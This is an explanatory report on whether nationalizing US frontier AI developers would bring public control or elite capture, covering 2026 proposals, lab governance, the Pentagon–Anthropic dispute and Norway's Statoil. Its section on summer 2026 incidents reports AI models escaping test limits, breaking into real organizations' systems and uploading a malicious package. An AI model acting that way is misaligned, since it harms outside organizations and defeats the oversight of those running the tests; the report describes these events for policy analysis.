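# Would nationalizing frontier AI developers deliver public control or elite capture?

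## What nationalizing an AI developer means and how to judge the result

Nationalization is the transfer of a private company, or a controlling part of it, into state ownership. The result is a state-owned enterprise, a company or public corporation in which the state holds a controlling interest. During the twentieth century, governments of very different kinds nationalized coal mines, railways, oil fields and power stations. In the United States, nationalization is now being discussed for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

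Supporters expect nationalization to put the technology under public control. Opponents expect elite capture, in which a small group (officeholders, managers, security services or connected businesses) uses a public enterprise for its own ends. Both have happened to state-owned enterprises, and their long history provides some evidence about the conditions that favour each.

### Supporters and opponents in 2026

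Calls to nationalize AI go back to the period after ChatGPT's release in 2022, and in 2026 they reached Congress and the White House. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill that would move half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. His office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026), argues for this on the grounds that AI grew out of humanity's collective knowledge and that the public should have the power to slow it down. In late September, President Donald Trump told *TIME* that he would not nationalize the leading labs but "might" take shares in them, according to Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

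The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) went further at the end of October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Some readers thought he wanted a bailout. He replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, and that the government could take the companies using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing private industry toward national defence. Other supporters of nationalization would wait for a crash. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that any public bailout of the industry should end in public ownership, and Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (2026) make a similarly conditional case in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*.

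Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, rejects both full government ownership and equity stakes. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that officials would end up deciding which firms and technical approaches deserve support. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable rules. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, worries more about speech. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) quotes his warnings about "corporate-government fusion" and about a government AI that could rewrite history and enforce ideological conformity.

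Senator Sanders and Sacks both fear that a handful of people will control a very powerful technology, though Sanders is worried about company founders and Sacks about officials. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, thinks the nationalizers have the momentum. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Karp had spent six months telling other executives to expect a takeover.

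### Ownership and control

Owning a company and controlling it are different things, though the word "nationalization" suggests they go together. Shareholders get part of the profit and can usually vote for directors. Control means deciding what the company does, including which models it trains, who may use them, and when it releases them. The US government owns about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but the other shareholders can outvote it. In 2008, a federal regulator took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives, while private investors kept their shares.

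For AI, The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs* emphasizes custody (who holds the files that make up a trained model), access to the model, and the authority to release it. Seizing the company is only the most extreme form of nationalization.

*Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, describes the options between regulation and a government takeover. It lists thirteen sets of measures, each ranging from light to heavy, and predicts that Washington will use heavier ones as its security concerns grow. It expects a full takeover only as a last resort, mainly for practical reasons. Some frontier labs are part of companies worth more than a trillion dollars, and a takeover would meet enormous legal and political resistance. Policymakers also credit private competition with the American lead, and lesser measures would probably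 give them what they want. These reasons are strong in ordinary times, but a government that came to see AI as a threat to national survival would probably find the money and fight the legal challenges, so the forecast depends on how frightened officials become.

The essay's central term, "soft nationalization", is too broad, though. Convergence Analysis agreed when a reader pointed out that monitoring, for example, is hardly nationalization of any kind. Thierer adds to the confusion by using "soft" for equity stakes and profit-sharing. A narrower, more useful definition is state control over a company's main decisions without ownership, through contracts, orders, licences or pressure. Strict licensing combined with government-approved executives would meet this definition, but reporting duties would not.

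| Step | Who appoints the managers | Who sees inside | Who can stop a release | Who takes the profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Private owners | Officials, as far as the law makes the company disclose | The company | Private owners |
| Licensing | Private owners | The licensing agency, for whatever it tests | The agency, by refusing a licence | Private owners |
| Priority access | Private owners | Government users, often in secret | The company | Private owners |
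| Veto rights (golden share) | Private owners, unless the veto covers appointments | The state, only if the terms say so | The state, if the veto covers releases | Private owners |
| Minority shares | The private majority; the state may get a director | The state's director, if it has one | The company's board | Both, in proportion |
| Majority ownership | The state | The state, through the board | The state, through the board | Both, in proportion |
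| Full ownership | The state | Ministers, and the public as far as the law requires | The state | The treasury |

Reporting duties only give officials information about the company. In the strictest version, the state posts permanent staff on site, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at American reactors. Licensing, modeled on drug approval, also lets an agency block a release, though the agency cannot tell the company what to build. Priority access gives the state first use of models and computing capacity. Armed forces care most about this step (the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 concerned the terms of military use). It does not slow a developer down and may well speed it up.

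The state can hold veto rights through a golden share, which lets it block specified decisions whatever its financial stake. The veto covers only those decisions, so a veto over foreign buyers will not stop a dangerous model. Minority shares, which Convergence Analysis puts at 10 to 25%, bring dividends and perhaps a seat on the board. A majority stake, such as the one the US government took in General Motors in 2009, lets the state choose the board. The 50% stake in the Sanders bill is enough to block an ordinary shareholder vote but not to carry one alone. Full ownership removes the remaining private shareholders, who have a financial reason to sue the managers or criticize them in public.

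The state's power to stop a release does not grow steadily with its share of the company, because a licensing agency can stop one without owning any stock, while a government with a quarter of the stock cannot.

### The chain of delegation and where it breaks

Even when the state fully owns a company, the public controls its managers only indirectly. Citizens delegate authority through parliament and ministers to a board and its managers, and control can fail at each step. In the United States, Congress and the President's administration take the place of parliament and ministers.

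Citizens choose a parliament every few years, on dozens of issues at once, and the release of one AI model is unlikely to decide an election. The first link therefore depends on journalists, auditors and opposition members uncovering problems so that voters can punish those responsible, which secrecy prevents. Security services have good reasons to classify work on a technology that helps with espionage and cyberattack, but classification can also hide waste, illegal surveillance or a failed safety test. These services may also become the enterprise's most important customer, shifting its priorities toward their own without a vote. The Cairo Review notes that the voluntary testing of companies' new models under Trump's June 2026 executive order is already classified.

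Parliament can question ministers, cut budgets and, in some systems, dismiss a government, but ministers control the appointments and most of the paperwork. A minister may be able to capture a state enterprise without breaking any law, by giving jobs to allies, steering contracts to swing districts and keeping prices low until after an election. An AI developer would also give a minister influence over what people read and knowledge of what they ask, which a coal mine could not. This is the core of Sacks's objection, and it would apply to a government of either party.

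The board sits between ministers and managers, and in principle it keeps politicians out of daily business and supervises managers. Ministers can fill it with loyalists, or bypass it with a phone call that leaves no record and that nobody has to answer for later. Managers can win it over too, because they know more than anyone above them. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which the person who gives the orders cannot fully observe the person who carries them out. This gap in knowledge is wide in AI, because a minister who wants to know whether a model is safe must rely heavily on the people who built it, who may have chosen the tests and whose budgets depend on the answer.

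A nationalized developer would still depend on private suppliers. It would need advanced chips, most of them from Nvidia, and very likely data centres owned by Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Suppliers that the state cannot replace can set their own prices and sometimes dictate policy. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI, since they host the models and can detect problems early.

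A company can also influence the government that owns a share of it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby interprets a federal stake as a signal to investors that the government backs Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and will make sure he gets contracts. On that interpretation, the company captures the government. Thierer, at the R Street Institute, expects similar cronyism and regulatory capture.

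Under the Sanders bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, public control would pass through several steps. Congressional leaders would submit lists of candidates, the president would nominate and the Senate would confirm the members of a seven-person commission, and the commission would designate company directors. Each extra step makes it harder for one officeholder to seize the enterprise, but also harder for voters to work out whom to blame.

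### Three tests that a reader can check

Ministers and executives nearly always say that they answer to the public and put safety first, so these statements are weak evidence. Events are better evidence, and they can be used for three tests: accountability, priority for safety, and dispersion of power.

Accountability depends on what happens after a failure: whom the enterprise tells the truth and how soon, who loses their post, and which of the people it harmed receive compensation. An inquiry that names a director is substantial evidence of accountability. The rank of those who lose their posts also matters, since an enterprise can dismiss an operator to protect a minister.

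Safety is best judged by what an enterprise does when safety conflicts with output or prestige, because most enterprises are careful when care requires no sacrifice. The most informative cases are those in which someone gave a warning, but heeding it would have meant missing a production target, delaying a launch or hurting the nation's reputation. They show what the managers did with the warning and what happened to the person who gave it. For a frontier AI developer, the equivalent would be a model that fails a safety test in the same week that a rival releases a better one.

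Power is more dispersed when more people and institutions can block the enterprise's leaders, in practice as well as on paper. These may include courts, an independent regulator, unions, minority shareholders, an opposition party, and competitors to whom staff and customers could leave. An assessment of nationalization should compare the dispersion of power before and after. Nationalization can concentrate power by replacing five competing companies with one ministry. It can also disperse power by subjecting a private monopoly to parliamentary questions that it never had to answer before.

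The evidence on all three is biased because open societies hold inquiries into their state enterprises and publish the findings, which makes those enterprises look scandalous. An enterprise in a closed society may look clean for decades because nobody could safely report its scandals. A lack of reported scandal at a secretive enterprise is therefore only weak evidence that none occurred.

### What to compare state ownership with

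State ownership of AI developers should be judged against private ownership as it actually exists. Private companies have their own chain of delegation, from shareholders to directors to managers, and it also fails. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it, and he was back within days. Ackerman cites the dismissal against Altman and complains that outsiders cannot see into the labs. Schneier and Sanders argue that OpenAI and Anthropic each began as a safeguard against reckless corporate development and then gave way to the same market incentives. A state enterprise that hides an accident has failed, but its conduct should be compared with what a private owner would have disclosed. Nationalization likewise should not be measured against Thierer's general taxes and regulations until Congress passes them.

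In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared a US government project with lightly regulated private development on four dangers. They judged the risk of humans losing control of AI to be high under both. They rated the risk of misuse low for the government project and high for private development, and listed limited spread of dangerous capabilities among the government project's advantages. They rated the risks of war and "lock-in", meaning harmful conditions that become permanent, such as a stable authoritarian regime, high for the government project and medium for private development. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and the two researchers prefer an international halt to either course. Their government project is also a race for global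 dominance, which accounts for some of the war risk whoever owns the laboratories. Still, the ratings make it plausible that nationalizing a developer would reduce one danger and increase another.

No country has yet run a nationalized frontier developer for long enough to leave a record, so the evidence has to come from older industries. This report uses Norway, China, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and South Africa because they are varied and well documented. They include democracies and one-party states, and their cases cover oil, coal, electricity and nuclear energy. They are not a random sample of state ownership, since choosing well-documented cases favors disasters, which produce more inquiries and archives than competent management does. The six countries can show how public control holds or breaks down, but not how often each happens.

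## Who controls frontier AI companies in the United States now

Shareholders usually elect a company's directors. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers that have published most about their own governance, small bodies that answer to no investor choose all or most of the directors, even though investors supplied most of the capital. After nationalization, ministers or commissioners would replace these bodies.

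### Anthropic's trust and its seven founders

Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026. It closed its share sale on November 20, after investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) cites a press estimate that values the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. The buyers acquired a claim on future profits but almost no say in how the company earns them, because two special shares, which carry no right to profit, outvote theirs.

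The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds one of the two special shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board (four of seven directors). A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else shareholders decide, including the election of the remaining three directors. Ordinary shareholders divide the other 49.9%, and issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' vote.

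The founders' power therefore has little to do with their wealth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, owned only about 2% of the company, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026). Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of his or her stock, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that they could give away 98% and keep control. This version of founder control is new, but founder control is common in the industry. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock.

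The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days, and their extra votes pass to the ordinary shareholders. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares. The trust's share has no expiry date, but this does not make the trust permanent. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and the employees, who hold a class of stock that votes on a few narrow matters, can together overrule the trust. Outsiders had little chance to check this before the filing, because the agreement that governs the trust was still not public when loops (2026) described the company's governance in *Anthropic's corporate structure* in early October.

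The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. At the time of the filing, the four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), so their influence over the models depends on the directors they pick.

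The trust can even lose its board majority temporarily. In early October it had filled only three of its four seats, leaving a board of six, and the rules at the time let the chief executive break ties. Because of that vacancy, the chief executive, who was supposed to answer to the trust's directors, could have outvoted them.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a profit-making subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it reorganized into the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation that runs the business. Directors of a public benefit corporation must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26% of the business when the reorganization closed, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees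 and other investors held the rest. Although the foundation was not the largest shareholder, special voting rights let it alone appoint every director of the business.

Those rights have no end date and last as long as the foundation keeps a special class of stock. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the foundation's board can decide to give that stock up. The foundation must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. Notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives the state time to object. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute over the agreement.

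Under the memorandum, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide a safety or security question. This rule is stricter than Anthropic's general duty to balance the interests of shareholders, the people it affects and its public purpose. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Delaware's attorney general obtained similar commitments. State officials therefore shaped part of OpenAI's safety governance through their authority over charities, without buying any stock.

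Largely the same people enforce these rules and run the business. When the reorganization closed, every foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. OpenAI promised that within a year a second foundation director would not sit on the company's board. Transformer reports complaints that the two boards are virtually identical and that their members largely defer to Altman. Not For Private Gain's *November update* points to another gap, since the foundation has the sole right to hire the company's directors but shares the right to fire them.

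Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, joined the foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026. He may make the committee harder to ignore. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But pressure from investors may grow. OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June, though it had not decided on the timing, according to Wehner (2026), *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.

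### The break-ins of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models from several companies entered real organizations' computer systems during tests. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four such incidents. Testers had told its Claude models that their cybersecurity exercises were simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

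In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic attributed the incidents to the models' behaviour as well as the faulty set-up. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. British government testers separately reported another incident.

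Meta and Google also confirmed that their AI models had broken into other companies' systems. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported Google's a month later (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, writes that OpenAI's agents had also escaped their limits and entered outside systems without its researchers' knowledge (*OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*).

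The companies' disclosures count in favour of private control, and Anthropic was unusually critical of its own product in its disclosure. But the disclosures are weaker evidence of candour than they seem, because the victims were outside organizations that could have gone public themselves. Disclosing an accident that nobody outside the laboratory could have noticed would be stronger evidence.

OpenAI's treatment of its own safety staff is less reassuring. By early October it had dismissed three of them, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator. Accounts differ on why the three were dismissed. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight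 bodies, they denied leaking to the press and argued that they had followed the working norms of the time. They also warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

The letter gives one side of a dispute between OpenAI and people it has just fired. But employees who investigate accidents are among the few who can contradict a company's official account, so their fear would matter even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) sees the episode as a sign that, for now, the laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

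### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The federal government owns no part of Anthropic, but it has put the company under heavy pressure. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* recounts that after this disagreement Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, imposed sanctions on the company under two supply-chain laws. Such laws let the government exclude suppliers whose products could expose it to sabotage or spying.

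The two laws led to two court cases, which ended differently. On August 27, 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation and closed the case, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. It held that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

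On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic had defeated one designation but remained under the other.

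The government's security argument has some force. An arms maker cannot alter a missile it delivered last year, but an AI developer may be able to change or withdraw a model while the armed forces depend on it. A commander would want to know that a disagreement with the developer could not disable a system during an operation.

There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can cut the defence budget, but neither can remove Anthropic's trustees or founders. If a supplier's terms of service bind the military, a few private citizens can veto part of defence policy. People who welcome these limits might object if another owner used the same power to refuse help to an ally under attack.

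The simplest argument for Anthropic is that a seller may decide what it sells. If the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could have bought from a competitor instead of branding the company a security risk. The California ruling supports this argument. Ordinary democratic control may also be too weak to check the two uses Anthropic refused. For example, a supplier may be one of the few outsiders who know that a secret surveillance programme exists.

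The argument about autonomous weapons depends more on reliability, which a developer is well placed to judge. The summer's break-ins strengthened Anthropic's case because Claude models had attacked real organizations after discounting evidence that the targets were real. A weapon that made the same mistake could kill people.

Anthropic refused the state and survived. It lost in the appeals court in September, and less than two months later it sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. This kind of resistance depends heavily on private ownership, because a government can replace the managers of a state-owned developer if they refuse an order. But Anthropic's leaders chose the limits it defended, without a decision by any elected body. If they had objected to neither use, the public could not have made them refuse. Congress could settle the matter by writing limits on both uses into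 law. Those limits would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied it, and voters would know whom to blame for them.

### Directed restrictions and voluntary tests

Washington can also influence which models reach the public. At the start of June 2026, President Trump had not yet issued an expected order on AI, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that it could require companies to share new models with the government before release. The executive order he issued later that month instead set up a voluntary system for giving the government 30-day access to new models.

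The same month, the government directed a restriction on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. The restriction was temporary, and by November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was publishing scores for a newer public model in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Still, the restriction gave officials influence over one product of a company in which the state had no shares or board seat.

The restriction and the Pentagon's sanctions make it harder to call the 30-day tests purely voluntary. A company that declines to take part breaks no rule, but it may worry about its next contract or model. Investors have noticed the danger, and *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) names the president in its headline about Anthropic's filing. The public can't easily supervise this kind of pressure, because a company may comply before anyone issues an order that a court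 could review.

Anthropic's founders and directors still make its main decisions, so none of this amounts to soft nationalization in the narrow sense. Some in Congress have considered going further. A draft bill by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, mentions "potential nationalization". The draft has no legal force, but it may still affect negotiations, because a company that thinks a takeover is possible has more reason to accept milder demands.

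### How the present arrangement does on the three tests

Private control provides poor accountability. Ordinary shareholders cannot remove Anthropic's leaders, and the company warns them in its prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. People whom its models might harm have even less power, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance the interests it must weigh. OpenAI must at least meet regularly with California's attorney general, an elected official, and publish an annual report on its mission.

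A stock market listing makes a company a little more accountable. Anthropic must now publish results every quarter and can be sued if it misleads investors. Vonk observes that the first risk listed in its prospectus is that its models have behaved in unintended or misaligned ways and may do so again. But securities law protects investors, and a danger to other people may have little effect on the share price.

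The evidence on safety is mixed. Anthropic initially held one model back from wide release because its hacking abilities had gone too far, and the founders cite this in their letter to investors as proof that they will accept a competitive disadvantage. But Mowshowitz, after reading the filing, concluded that Anthropic would not slow frontier model development on its own and would wait for the whole industry to do so. He also found that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

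Financial commitments make slowing down harder. Hoffman and colleagues found $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing, and a company with such bills needs revenue from new models. OpenAI employees have noticed the problem, and 394 of them signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. Competition thus weakens the safety rules at both companies, including OpenAI's rule that directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests. A director who cares only about the mission can still persuade himself that it requires OpenAI to stay ahead.

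Power is very concentrated inside each company. At Anthropic, seven founders and at most five trustees choose the whole board. Power is more dispersed across the industry: several developers compete for customers and staff, two state attorneys general can question OpenAI, and a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon. Dissenters can also leave. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible development, and Korbak had worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI.

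The effect of nationalization on this last test would depend on how many developers the state took over. If it bought one, private suppliers could still refuse the Pentagon, and a researcher whom the state dismissed could find work elsewhere. If it merged them all, the Pentagon would have no private suppliers and the researcher would have no other developer to work for. The courts and Congress would then have to provide nearly all the resistance that now comes from rival companies.

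## Norway: Statoil, later Equinor

Norway founded the oil company Statoil in 1972 and was its only owner until 2001. The company changed its name to Equinor in 2018, and the state still holds 67% of the shares. This was not strictly a nationalization, because parliament created a new company and gave it stakes in new fields, while foreign companies such as Mobil stayed and worked beside it. But Statoil was a powerful state-owned enterprise in a rich and stable democracy, so its history gives a good idea of how well public control can work when most conditions favour it.

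### Company, ministry and regulator

Norwegian politicians of different parties agreed that the oil should benefit the whole population. According to the Ministry of Petroleum and Energy's December 2000 proposal to parliament, *Ownership of Statoil and future management of the SDFI*, they thought legislation was necessary but not sufficient. They also wanted a company that would act for the state in the market.

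Norway divided the work among three bodies, so no single body would write the rules, enforce them and profit from them. Statoil explored for, produced and sold oil. A ministry made policy. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, created by the same decision as Statoil, supplied technical expertise and oversaw all the companies, including Statoil.

The civil service already knew something about oil by then. A temporary three-person Oil Office had done the preparatory work in the 1960s, and politicians had left it alone because they expected the search for oil to fail, according to geo365.no, a Norwegian geology site. Thurber and Istad, in *Norway's Evolving Champion*, think this kind of expertise mattered more than formal organization. Norway entered its oil era with an open democracy and officials who had regulated other natural resources. Those officials deliberately built up their own knowledge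 of petroleum, which made them less dependent on what the companies told them.

### How Statoil outgrew its supervisors

Statoil began with privileges its private competitors lacked. When the state awarded the Statfjord blocks in 1973, Statoil received 50% of each, and its partners paid its share of the exploration costs. From 1974 the state could also raise its stake in a field once it had proved commercial. Other companies therefore carried much of the risk of dry wells, while the state and Statoil could take a larger share of successful fields.

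The first chief executive, Arve Johnsen, was an experienced Labour politician, and Thurber and Istad describe how the company under him used its political influence to get better licensing terms. Krogh writes in *Curbing the cash flow*, a history for the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, that Statoil repeatedly won approval from politicians who had not taken the ministry's assessments into account. The ministry's officials felt that the company had overridden them, which later made them surprisingly willing allies of a Conservative reform.

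The chain of delegation broke when the company bypassed the people who knew enough to contradict it and went to politicians who knew less and trusted it more. Parliament had not lost interest in oil, and secrecy was not the main problem.

Statoil could get its way even against the government. In 1983 a parliamentary committee considered whether Statoil should replace Mobil as operator of the Statfjord field, the company that runs it on behalf of all its owners. The prime minister, the finance minister and the oil minister opposed the change, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *Changing the operator* (2019). Mobil used its submission to disparage Statoil, which annoyed so many committee members that their chairman believed there was already a majority for the fastest possible handover. Parliament gave Statoil the job in 1984.

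By then the Conservatives had been attacking the company for years. They said it was becoming a "state within the state", that it mixed commerce with administration, and that it had enough cash to waste society's resources. Forecasts from 1980 and 1981 indicated that Statoil might control a third of the government's revenue by about 2000. They assumed high oil prices, which did not last, but the worry was reasonable at the time. The group's revenue doubled in two years, from 17.5 billion kroner in 1982 to 35.6 billion in 1984, according to Statoil's annual report, *Årsberetning og regnskap 1984* (1985).

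Labour replied, with some justification, that a weaker Statoil could not compete with the big foreign companies. Thurber and Istad credit Statoil's freedom to think long term with technological breakthroughs and with helping to create a Norwegian oil services industry. But they also note that Statoil, with the state's full backing, faced few consequences for failure and sometimes ran far over budget. Economists call this a soft budget constraint, where the expectation that the state will cover losses weakens discipline on managers.

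### The 1984 reform

The Conservatives took office in 1981 and put two of Statoil's critics in charge of the oil ministry, Vidkunn Hveding as minister and Hans Henrik Ramm as his deputy. Early the next year the government appointed a commission under a Supreme Court judge, Jens Christian Mellbye, an exercise Labour called made to order. Under the commission's mandate, the state's total income from oil, direct or through Statoil, could not fall, and the state could not give up any rights. The commission could therefore propose moving money and power between parts of the state, but not shrinking the state's role.

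In 1983 the commission unanimously recommended sending a substantial part of Statoil's income straight to the treasury and ending the company's veto over its partners. It also proposed strengthening the ministry and directorate and helping two other Norwegian oil companies, Norsk Hydro and Saga. The changes would apply to existing licences, since otherwise they would have made no practical difference for many years. Someone at Statoil told a Labour newspaper that the proposals were an amputation rather than a clipping of wings.

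Companies that develop a field together each hold a percentage of the licence, pay that percentage of the costs and receive that percentage of the income. Statoil had held the state's percentage. The reform split most of Statoil's holdings, leaving it a smaller part and giving the rest directly to the state as the State's Direct Financial Interest. In two large fields, Gullfaks and Troll, the government proposed to take 73 of Statoil's 85 percentage points. Kvadsheim's *From Statoil to the State* gives the division of Gullfaks before and after the reform, along with Labour's rival plan to split the public stake equally.

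| Owner of Gullfaks | Before 1985 | Labour's proposal | From 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statoil | 85% | 42.5% | 12% |
| The state directly | none | 42.5% | 73% |
| Norsk Hydro | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Saga | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The other main change was that Statoil could no longer carry or block decisions in licences with its own vote alone. It had to persuade at least one other company.

Resistance also came from inside the governing coalition. Finn Isaksen, the agriculture minister and a former Statoil director, wanted to soften the financial effects. Arne Rettedal, a Conservative minister and prominent politician in Stavanger, Statoil's home town, asked the prime minister to exempt existing fields. A state enterprise can evidently gain allies in a cabinet without bribery, through politicians who have served on its board or have ties to a town that depends on it.

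On 12 March 1984, with the parties still far apart, Labour invited the government to talks. After party leaders met four times in two weeks, Labour accepted the reform in principle and received one large concession, which let Statoil keep its full 50% of the Norwegian part of Statfjord, the company's most important source of income.

Parliament then approved the reform, though historians at the Petroleum Museum disagree about the vote. Krogh writes that parliament was unanimous on 8 June 1984, while Meland, in *Clipping Statoil's wings and the Statfjord effect*, writes that the right-wing Progress Party voted against. Krogh (2021), in *Vingeklippingen av Statoil*, also calls the parliamentary committee's recommendation unanimous, but a few members could still have voted against it in the full chamber. Only the minutes of the sitting can show which account is right. In both accounts, Labour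 and the governing parties voted together, which probably explains why later governments of both left and right kept the reform.

### Why the state got less money at first

The reform took effect on 1 January 1985, and for several years it did the opposite of what was intended. The state had taken over a share of the costs as well as the income, and many of its new holdings were in fields still under construction. It also had to repay the companies for what they had already spent. Investment in Gullfaks had reached 9.3 billion kroner by the start of 1985, so the state's 73% share came to about 6.8 billion. Statoil demanded more than 10 billion for Gullfaks, Oseberg and Heimdal together.

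Statoil kept Statfjord, which was cheap to run and profitable even at a low oil price. The price slumped in 1986, and by 1988, Meland records, the treasury's net cash flow from petroleum was almost zero. The state's direct holdings cost more than they earned until 1996, eleven years after the reform. Politicians had wanted to take cash from a company that was too powerful, but for a time the reform relieved Statoil of its most expensive projects.

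In the long run the design worked, and the direct holdings became a large source of public income. But Statoil still managed these holdings for the state and sold their oil. In 1999 its board told the ministry that it was not always profitable for the company to get the most out of them. The board was admitting a conflict of interest, but it was also arguing that the state should move the holdings into a company, and Statoil was an obvious candidate. Parliament granted part of this request in 2001. It listed Statoil on the stock exchange and agreed to sell 15% of the direct holdings to Statoil and 6.5% to other companies, as the Oil & Gas Journal's *OTC told privatized Statoil won't be old firm in 'a new dress'* (2001) reported. A separate state company was to manage the rest.

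The other gap was supervision of Statoil itself. The reformers took money and votes away from the company but proposed nothing to strengthen political control of it, because they wanted to protect its commercial freedom and keep business separate from administration. Hveding, who had started the reform as minister, was deputy chairman of Statoil's board by the time the company published its report for 1984. His appointment could have given the reform an advocate inside Statoil or given Statoil another political ally.

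### The American losses

Between 2008 and 2011, Statoil bought onshore oil and gas holdings in the United States, assuming that prices would stay high, but prices collapsed in 2014. By the end of 2019 the company had written off $9.2 billion on its American onshore business. In autumn 2020 its chairman, Jon Erik Reinhardsen, told a parliamentary hearing that total losses on its American investments had passed $24.5 billion, according to newsinenglish.no's *Oil ministers and Equinor grilled*.

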